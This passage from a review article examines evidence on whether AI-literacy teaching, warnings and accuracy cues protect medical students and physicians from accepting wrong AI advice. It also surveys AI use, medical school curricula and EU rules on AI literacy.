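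Finally, the French study wasn't randomised. The researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so one group may have been better at science or had a better teacher. Their analysis allowed for repeated answers from the same pupil but apparently not for pupils sharing a class, which can make a difference look more certain than it is. Twenty-seven pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test. If they were less keen or less able, their absence would have made the workshop look more effective.

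The results fit the idea that practice helps more than explanation alone, but they don't establish it. To find out, researchers could randomly assign pupils to a text, a workshop or neither, then give them all the same test with wrong answers. In a medical version of the workshop, students might compare a model's draft note with the patient's chart, then find and correct any lines the chart doesn't support.

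### Warnings that the AI can be wrong

A warning takes much less time than a workshop, and hospitals or developers can show one to every user. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested one on 186 fourth-year medical students. The students read three vignettes, each written to fit two diagnoses, and chose a diagnosis for each. They then saw feedback, presented as ChatGPT's, arguing for the other diagnosis. One group also saw a prominent message, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

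The students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out that the warning more than halved or more than doubled the odds of a change. The paper's title is therefore too strong, although the trial found no evidence that the warning worked.

The students gave little weight to ChatGPT's advice even without a warning. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it fully, they averaged 0.15, half the average in earlier research on advice. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the students already trusted ChatGPT so little that a warning could hardly lower their trust further. By contrast, most of the answers from Teng's students matched the error in a misleading explanation. Kıyak's students had already committed to a diagnosis, which may have made them harder to persuade.

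Every case fitted both diagnoses, so students could change their minds or keep their first answer without making an error. The trial therefore measured how readily students take advice, but not how well they recognise bad advice.

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) followed the design of Vicente's earlier experiment with medical students, in which participants classify tissue samples with a biased AI and then without it. Participants only had to judge which of two cell colours was more common, so each sample had a clear right answer. The AI gave the right label for 50 of 60 samples and the wrong label for all ten samples of one type.

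In the first experiment, 175 university students were told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told that 80% were correct, or given no figure. The other two experiments, with participants recruited online, used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes.

| Errors on the type of sample that the AI got wrong | Warned, AI on | Not warned, AI on | Warned, AI off | Not warned, AI off |
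|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (told "20% wrong" or no figure) | 13% | 29% | 7% | 19% |
| Experiment 2 (general warning or none) | 17% | 30% | 14% | 28% |
| Experiment 3 (general warning or none) | 32% | 35% | 15% | 24% |

In the second experiment, which gives the clearest support for warnings, warned participants made about half as many errors as unwarned ones. The third experiment used the same warning but found no significant difference between warned and unwarned participants, whether the AI was on or off. A group in that experiment who worked without AI throughout got only 4% of these samples wrong in the first phase, so even warned participants made about eight times as many errors as this group.

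In the third experiment, warned and unwarned participants did not differ significantly in how many errors they made after the AI was off. This is the comparison that tests the warning, and the 15% and 24% in the table are consistent with a modest benefit or none. Vicente and Matute still conclude that the warning reduced the AI's lasting influence, because unwarned participants made significantly more errors than the group who had never used the AI, while warned participants did not.

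The researchers also recommend that developers state how often an AI is wrong rather than how often it is right. With the AI on, students who read "80% correct" made errors on 20% of the misleading samples, compared with 13% for students who read "20% wrong", but this difference was not significant either. The advice may be sensible, since it is easy to follow, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

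The warnings didn't noticeably reduce people's use of correct advice. That is reassuring, but the task was so easy that participants could classify most samples without help. A clinician who wrongly rejects advice about an unfamiliar drug can't work out the right answer alone as easily.

### Telling people to be sceptical

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested a stronger instruction on harder tasks. Across four experiments, 131 participants classified geometric shapes by rules they had to work out, or judged whether pictures were photographs or AI-generated images. They did this first alone and then, at least a day later, with advice they believed came from an AI. The accuracy of the advice started at about 90%, fell in steps to 45%, and then returned to 90%.

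Everyone heard that the AI performed well but could make errors. One group also heard that human intuition is a useful guide to those errors and that they should remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI's advice.

| | Told to be sceptical | Given information only |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | 44.2% | 46.0% |
| Right advice accepted | 85.1% | 85.9% |

The instruction made almost no difference. Given the experiments' overall mix of right and wrong advice, sceptical participants accepted an estimated four fewer wrong recommendations per 1,000, but also about six fewer right ones. A more detailed analysis compared each person's performance with and without advice. It found that right advice helped the sceptical group slightly less than the other group, and that any protection against wrong advice was too small to distinguish from zero.

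Participants who trusted the AI more gained more from its correct advice and lost more from its wrong advice. This is only a correlation, but it suggests why telling people to distrust AI in general may not leave them better off. Such a warning doesn't tell them which advice to distrust, so they avoid some of the harm but also lose some of the benefit.

TRR 318, the research centre behind the study, quotes Peters as saying that participants' trust in the AI fell as its advice worsened and did not return to its original level when the advice improved. The paper's results also show a fall in trust, although its abstract mistakenly describes a rise. A clinician who has just seen a model make several mistakes might similarly keep doubting it after an update has fixed them.

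A more selective message may work better. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?* reports a randomised trial of materials meant to help people think about which health questions to ask ChatGPT. The participants were Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education. They saw a short animation, a set of images or neither, and the analysis included 592 of them.

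Participants then rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT different questions, on a scale up to 5. For higher-risk questions, which would normally need a clinician's interpretation, the average rating was 2.42 after the animation, 2.69 after the images and 3.12 in the control group. The groups did not differ significantly on lower-risk questions. Both the animation and the images also increased knowledge of ChatGPT and reduced trust in its answers.

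Participants became more cautious where caution matters most but not everywhere, which is the result supporters of AI literacy hope for. But the trial measured intentions, and someone who plans not to ask a chatbot about chest pain may still do so at three in the morning. The trial also didn't test whether participants could recognise a wrong answer.

### Physicians who had all taken AI training

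Three randomised trials by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues at Lahore University of Management Sciences come much closer to clinical work. All the participants were physicians who had trained in AI before the experiment, so the trials show how trained physicians perform under different conditions, not the effect of the training.

The first, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, recruited 60 physicians in Pakistan, 58 of whom finished. The university LUMS reports that *Nature Health* published it. The physicians had 75 minutes to work through up to six vignettes, using conventional resources alone or with GPT-4o. Graders scored their lists of possible diagnoses, the evidence they gave for and against each one, and their proposed next steps.

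Physicians with GPT-4o averaged 71.4%, and those without it averaged 42.6%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 27.5 points, and the two groups took about the same time. The researchers conclude that the result underscores the "critical need for AI education". The result is strong evidence that GPT-4o helped these physicians, but both groups had received the same education, so the 27.5 points are the benefit of access to the model rather than of the education.

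An earlier American trial seems to strengthen the case for training. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found no significant benefit from giving physicians a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI from Population Statistics to Individual Care* summarises the results for its 50 participants. The table compares these results with those from Pakistan and includes the models' own scores, calculated from the reported differences.

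| | American trial | First trial in Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without the model | 74% | 42.6% |
| Physicians with the model | 76% | 71.4% |
| Model alone | about 90% | about 83% |

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) mentions recent work suggesting that AI support may help more when combined with AI-literacy training. The contrast in the table could be an example, but the trials also differed in their models, time limits and participants. The American physicians started much closer to the model's score, so they could gain at most about 16 points by copying it, while those in Pakistan could gain about 40. In both trials, physicians with the model scored lower than the model alone, by about 14 points in the American trial and 11.5 in the other. Training may have contributed to the larger benefit, but the two groups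 were too different for the comparison to show how much.

The second trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested the effect of wrong advice. Its 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. They diagnosed six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

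| | Error-free advice | Errors in half the advice | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Right diagnosis ranked first | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The 14-point loss is an average over all six vignettes. If the physicians lost nothing on the three with sound advice, they lost about 28 points on the three with flawed advice. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the loss among those who did was presumably larger.

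The course covered critical evaluation and lasted twenty hours, far more teaching than most busy clinicians are likely to get. Physicians who took it were still vulnerable to wrong advice, though the course may have helped them. They lost 14 points on average. If untrained physicians would have lost 28 under the same conditions, the course halved the loss. If they would also have lost 14, it made no difference. To find out, researchers would have to give the same flawed recommendations to similar physicians who had not yet taken the course.

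Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raise a different objection in their reply to the trial, arguing that wrong information from any source would have this effect. A physician who reads a consultant's mistaken letter or an outdated textbook may also reach the wrong diagnosis. The trial had no group that received the same errors from a person or a book, so it doesn't show that physicians defer to a machine more than to another adviser.

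The objection matters for what to teach, because if the source of the advice makes no difference, a course on weighing any second opinion might help as much as one on language models. It matters less for patient safety, because a wrong recommendation can harm a patient whether or not the doctor would have believed the same advice from a colleague. A model can also advise far more doctors than one mistaken colleague can.

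### A lecture followed by a case

Medical schools are more likely to offer a single lecture than a 20-hour course. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave second-year students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then a diagnostic case with a built-in chatbot. The students ranked the possible diagnoses before and after using the chatbot.

Of 185 students, 65 became more accurate, 26 became less accurate and 94 did not change. The weakest students improved most, but part of that pattern is unavoidable because students who start with the lowest possible score cannot get worse and those who start with the highest cannot improve.

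Students who improved and students who got worse both rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy did not change. Both groups could apparently tell that the AI had affected their answers, but not whether it had helped. Hayden and colleagues interpret this as a sign of automation bias. They recommend combining coursework on AI with practice cases and a teacher-led discussion.

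The recommendation is reasonable, but every student attended the lecture, so the study can't show whether it had any effect. Without the lecture, more or fewer than 26 students might have got worse. The students also worked on only one case, and a chatbot's accuracy could differ for other diseases.

### Cues attached to a particular answer

General teaching and warnings don't show which answer is wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to supply that information in the third trial from Lahore. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports results for 72 physicians with AI training, who worked on six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

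One group of physicians saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Each rating was the average of scores from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, although the true benefit could be as low as 1.4 points or as high as 13.9.

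The trial did not test the benchmark figure and the traffic light separately, but the traffic light may account for most of the effect. The benchmark figure is a general warning, much like "20% wrong", while a red light beside one recommendation shows a busy physician which one to check.

The errors in the experiment may also have been easier for the traffic light to detect than errors in a clinic would be. The researchers inserted them into ChatGPT's recommendations, so the other three models had no particular reason to make the same mistakes. Real errors may come from gaps or misleading patterns that several models share. All three might then approve a wrong answer, and a green light could make it even more convincing. A trial with naturally occurring errors would better show how well the method works in practice.

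Like the other two trials, this one does not show what the training added. The cues might have worked equally well without it, or physicians might need some training to interpret a rating sensibly.

### Whether people who know more about AI rely on it better

Puppart and Aru cite two studies that compared people with different levels of AI knowledge rather than teaching them about AI. In a 2021 study of antidepressant choice by Jacobs and colleagues, clinicians who called themselves "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation as those who were "extremely familiar" with it. In a 2023 study by Horowitz and Kahn, set in national security, people with more background knowledge of AI tended to show less over-reliance and less under-reliance.

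These findings only weakly support the case for AI literacy. Clinicians who know about machine learning may also be more experienced in research or more confident in their own judgement, and either could explain why they follow an AI less. The sevenfold difference also concerns agreement with the AI, which is a mistake only when the AI is wrong.

However, researchers at Aalto University in Finland reported in 2025 that people with higher AI literacy were more overconfident about how well they had done with an AI's help. People who are comfortable with the technology may see less reason to check its answers. If so, a course could raise students' confidence in using AI more than their skill.

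Before giving pupils the science problems, Clerc and colleagues had them answer a questionnaire about generative AI, including whether they knew ChatGPT's limits and considered its answers reliable. The scores had almost no correlation with the pupils' results on the problems (r = 0.01, where 1 would be a perfect correlation) and did not reliably predict how they used the chatbot. The questionnaire may have measured AI literacy poorly, because it mixed knowledge with attitudes such as trust and nobody had formally validated it for this age group. Even so, the workshop changed what pupils did much more clearly than what they reported about themselves. A medical school that evaluated a course only by asking students how much they had learned could miss a real benefit or report one that doesn't exist.

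An accurate idea of how often an AI is wrong may not be enough to protect people from its mistakes. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, students who received no accuracy figure made the most errors on the samples that the AI got wrong. Yet they estimated afterwards that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time, which was closer to the true figure of 17% than the estimates of the two groups who had received a figure.

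## Surveys of what clinicians and students know and are taught

The physicians in the Lahore trials had all trained in AI. Most US physicians now use AI at work, but few report much training in it. The best current figures come from the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which ran in January and February 2026 and had 1,692 participants.

### How many physicians and students use AI

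| AMA survey | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use at least one kind of AI tool in their practice | 38% | 48% | 72% |
| Unsure which AI tools their practice offers | no such category | 18% | 9% |
| No AI use | 62% | 34% | 19% |

The AMA put the 2026 figure at 81% in its press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*. That includes the 9% who were unsure as well as the 72% who use a tool, so 72% is the better estimate. Even this may be a little high, because physicians who are interested in AI may be more willing to answer a survey about it. The 72% is also based on only 1,342 of the participants. If none of the other 350 used AI, the share would be 57%.

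Physicians most commonly used AI to summarise medical research and standards of care, and the share doing so rose from 13% in 2024 to 39% in 2026. Over the same period, the share using it to summarise patients' charts rose from 12% to 28%, and the share using it to help with diagnosis rose from 12% to 17%. Physicians therefore use AI most for reading and writing, where it is easy to overlook an unsupported reference or a missing line in a chart.

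About 27% of physicians had received no AI training from any source, and only about 8% had received what they described as "a lot" (11% of those with any training). 92% wanted more. The AMA provides such training, so it has an interest in that result, but physicians have little obvious reason to exaggerate how much they want it.

Figures for students come from smaller surveys with different questions. In *When AI Becomes the First Consultant*, Ortiz-Prado and Vasconez-Gonzalez (2026) cite an Austrian study of 438 students in which 80% had used AI for their studies or assignments, and a Nigerian study in which 44% reported using it during clinical training. The Austrian figure includes anyone who has ever asked a chatbot to explain a concept, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that Austrian students rely on AI more.

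### What they know about it

Clinicians may recognise a problem without knowing its name. In *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, Marchi and Corbetta (2026) surveyed 118 lung specialists from ten countries, recruited through professional networks. In the survey, 38% said they were already familiar with automation bias. After the questionnaire defined the term, 81% agreed that it was clinically relevant.

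Marchi and Corbetta interpret this 43-point gap as a lack of "conceptual literacy": the specialists sense the risk but lack the vocabulary to discuss it. That seems a fair reading of the 38%. The 81% is harder to interpret because people tend to agree with sensible-sounding statements, especially in a questionnaire mostly about the risks of AI. The two questions also measure different things, so the gap doesn't show a change over time. A specialist could know the term and still accept a wrong suggestion, or never have heard of it and check everything.

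In the largest survey of students, respondents judged their own knowledge. *AI Literacy Among Chinese Medical Students* (Li, Tsuei and Wu, 2026) analysed answers from 80,355 students at 109 medical schools. (The abstract gives 80,335, but the counts of men and women add up to 80,355.) China's National Center for Health Professions Education Development ran the survey in 2024, and 73.9% of the students it approached took part, an unusually high rate for a survey of this size.

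The researchers divided AI literacy into three parts and converted each to a score from 0 to 100.

| Part | What students reported | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Their proficiency in basic AI concepts, machine learning tools, analysis of medical data and AI ethics, each rated low, medium or high | 76.0 |
| Attitude | Whether they viewed AI in teaching and in learning negatively, neutrally or positively | 71.6 |
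| Behaviour | How often they used AI, and how they used it for study and writing | 32.5 |

A student who chose "medium" for all four knowledge items would score 50, so an average of 76 is about halfway between medium and high. It isn't the percentage of questions students answered correctly, since the items had no right answers. Similarly, the 32.5 for behaviour isn't the percentage of students who used AI, since the top of that scale includes using AI several times a day.

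Oddly, students considered themselves fairly knowledgeable about AI tools they seldom used. They may have read about the tools without trying them, or they may have known too little to notice the gaps in their knowledge. Students in the clinical phase rated their knowledge lower than those in earlier years, perhaps because they knew less or because work with patients had made them more modest. The survey can't distinguish between the explanations in either case.

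The instrument passed the usual statistical checks. Its four knowledge items scored 0.81 for internal consistency, which measures how far people who rate themselves highly on one item also do so on the others. A high score doesn't show that students know the material, because those who are confident about everything will answer all four items consistently even if they know little about any of them.

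A high score may not indicate a safer user, because no item covers false output or whether students check the AI's answers. Suppose one student rates their knowledge as high, welcomes AI in every part of their studies and pastes in its answers several times a day without checking them. Another rates their knowledge as medium, is neutral about AI and looks up every dose it gives. The first student would score higher on all three parts.

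In the same survey, differences between schools accounted for only 4.0% of the variation in students' self-rated knowledge scores. This suggests that either schools taught similar amounts about AI in 2024, perhaps very little, or their teaching barely affected how students rated themselves.

A small survey in Pakistan shows how far students' self-ratings can differ from their results on even a simple test. *Exploring Medical Students' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* (Shah, Faizan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 200 students at one college in Peshawar. Of these, 166 said they knew how to use AI, but only 107 chose the correct definition of it, and 83 confused it with an internet search engine. At least 59 of the students who said they could use AI therefore chose a wrong definition.

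In the same survey, 61% considered AI-generated answers factual, although 28.5% said that AI had given them wrong or misleading information during their studies. The question behind the first figure was crude, because someone who thinks that most of a chatbot's answers are true, which may well be right, had no better option than "yes". The sample was small and 40% of respondents were first-year students, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere.

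However, people can know a definition and still miss an error. In the French workshop study, pupils' questionnaire scores were only weakly related to their results with a chatbot. A better test would give people real output containing some errors, then count both the wrong statements they accept and the right ones they reject. Large surveys rarely use such a test, probably because it takes longer to write and mark than a page of self-ratings.

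### What medical schools teach

Medical schools have quickly added AI to their courses. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), which represents schools that award the MD degree, reports two of its surveys in *Artificial Intelligence Curricula in U.S. and Canadian Medical Schools* (2025). The surveys also covered osteopathic schools, which award the DO degree.

| | 2023 survey | 2024 survey |
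|---|---|---|
| Schools that took part | 166 | 182 |
| Taught AI anywhere in the curriculum | 88 (53%) | 140 (77%) |
| Taught AI in required courses | 61 (37%) | 107 (59%) |

Of the 140 schools that taught AI in the AAMC's 2024 survey, 76% required it, which is 59% of all the schools that took part. The survey mainly covered the 2023–24 academic year, so the figures are more than two years old and the current share is probably higher. A school that mentioned AI in a single required lecture also counts the same as one that taught a full course.

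Within required courses, 60 schools taught basic AI concepts and 57 taught the social, ethical and legal aspects of AI. Fewer covered AI in patient care (41), AI as an aid to learning (33), data analysis (31) or research and development (23). The AAMC reports the 60 schools as 73% because only about 82 schools answered that question. The 60 are a third of all participating schools, but some that skipped the question may also teach basic AI concepts.

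None of these six topics is specifically about prompting or checking output. A school may cover both under patient care, or cover neither. "Basic understanding" is also broad and could mean an hour on the history of AI or a lesson on why a model can write a false sentence as fluently as a true one. The survey therefore shows that many schools teach something about AI, but not how many teach about hallucination.

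Students also need an AI tool to practise with, but only 30% of schools gave them secure access to one for learning, and 94 of the 182 had no policy on appropriate use. If practice matters more than explanation, as the French workshop suggested, lack of access could be a bigger obstacle than too few lectures.

Teachers may not be ready either. *AI in UK Medical Education* (Gaur, Kirani Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 91% of medical faculty agreed that AI could improve medical education but only 12% were "very familiar" with it. AACOM, the osteopathic colleges' association, found more experience in a 2025 survey of 715 faculty at 49 institutions. Its *Strategic Overview & Phases of AI in OME* reports that 48.5% planned to bring AI into their teaching within a year and more than six in ten used it at least weekly, though using a chatbot every week doesn't qualify someone to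 explain how it fails.

Gaur and colleagues cite a survey of 210 trainee doctors in the UK, 193 of whom considered the AI training in their curriculum insufficient.

### How much the frameworks require about how models work

There is no settled list of what a medical graduate should know about AI. *What the AI era doctor should know* (2026), a review of competencies proposed for medical students in work published up to July 2025, calls the recommendations fragmented. The AAMC has since published *AI Competencies Across the Learning Continuum*, a national framework intended as a common standard for US students, residents and practising physicians.

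The table compares the aims in *Artificial Intelligence Competencies Across the Learning Continuum*, the AAMC's description of its project, with three other approaches: Gaur and colleagues' proposal for UK medical schools, Cao's three-tier proposal for hospital staff, and *AI literacy*, a guide by the German federal regulator Bundesnetzagentur for employers in any sector.

| Framework | What people should know about how AI works | What they should be able to do with its output |
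|---|---|---|
| AAMC project aims | A "shared foundation in core AI concepts" | Use and evaluate AI technologies |
| Gaur and colleagues | Concepts such as machine learning and biased data | Interpret output, recognise its limitations and explain its implications to patients |
| Cao, tier for all clinical staff | Practical tasks only | Find and correct an invented reference or dose |
| Bundesnetzagentur, first two stages | An overview of machine learning and language models, then the technical aspects of the system in use | Understand its opportunities and risks, for example through role play |

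The German guide recommends the most explicit technical content, although it isn't binding or specific to healthcare. Cao's basic tier includes the least technical content but describes the most useful test, because an assessor can see whether a nurse notices a wrong dose.

The AAMC aims and the UK proposal fall between these two. As worded, neither calls for a doctor to explain how a model chooses its next token or why training may reward a confident guess. A graduate could know that machine learning finds patterns in data, and that biased data produce biased results, without realising that a fluent sentence about a rare drug deserves more suspicion than one about a common drug. That gap matters only if the theory helps people decide what to check, and the trials haven't settled whether it does.

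Schools also have to fit technical teaching in with everything else they teach. The AAMC's *As AI takes on a bigger role in medical care* reports that two medical educators and an AI expert spoke at the association's annual meeting in November 2026. They urged schools to change quickly what they teach and how, and to focus on physicians' uniquely human skills.

### What the law and professional bodies require

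Article 4 of the AI Act still requires hospitals in the EU to take measures to support the AI literacy of their staff and of others who operate AI on their behalf, such as contractors. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* relaxed this duty in July 2026.

According to the regulation's preamble, the change was made because strict obligations would not suit every kind of organisation and would add to the cost of compliance, particularly for small businesses. The concern about cost may apply to a doctor's practice with four employees, but it is less persuasive for a large hospital that already runs compulsory training on infection control.

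An organisation must still fit the measures to what its staff already know, how they will use the system and whom it will affect. A hospital would therefore find it hard to justify giving the same short video to the finance office and to doctors who sign AI-drafted notes. The duty applies to chatbots as well as specialised systems. The law does not prescribe a course, certificate or test.

A hospital that does too little to build AI literacy may face consequences under other rules. The Bundesnetzagentur warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of an organisation's duty of care, especially if it leads to harm, and recommends keeping records of training. If a German hospital introduced an AI scribe without telling doctors that it can add findings nobody mentioned, and a patient received an unnecessary anticoagulant as a result, the softer wording of Article 4 might not protect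 the hospital from a claim.

Article 4 offers less to students. It may cover a medical student using a hospital's system on a ward, since the student is arguably acting on the hospital's behalf, but it would not normally cover a student revising with a public chatbot at home.

Professional bodies have mostly offered training rather than required it. In November 2025, the AMA's delegates voted to expand access to AI training for students, residents and practising physicians, as Henry (2025) reports in *Boost health AI training across medical education continuum*. The AMA has since introduced a case-based course on evaluating, implementing and overseeing AI, which counts towards continuing medical education. But the AMA doesn't license physicians, so doctors don't have to take the course.

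Gaur and colleagues report that neither the UK's General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, nor its National Health Service has an ethical framework for using AI in medical education. A national health training body developed a framework of AI capabilities for healthcare workers and a related education programme, but few medical schools have adopted the programme.

The preamble to the EU's amending regulation says that AI literacy should start in education and continue throughout life, and suggests that governments could draw on the AI Literacy Framework for Primary and Secondary Education for younger pupils. Neither that passage nor Article 4 mentions false output, so the law leaves schools and employers to decide whether to teach about hallucination.
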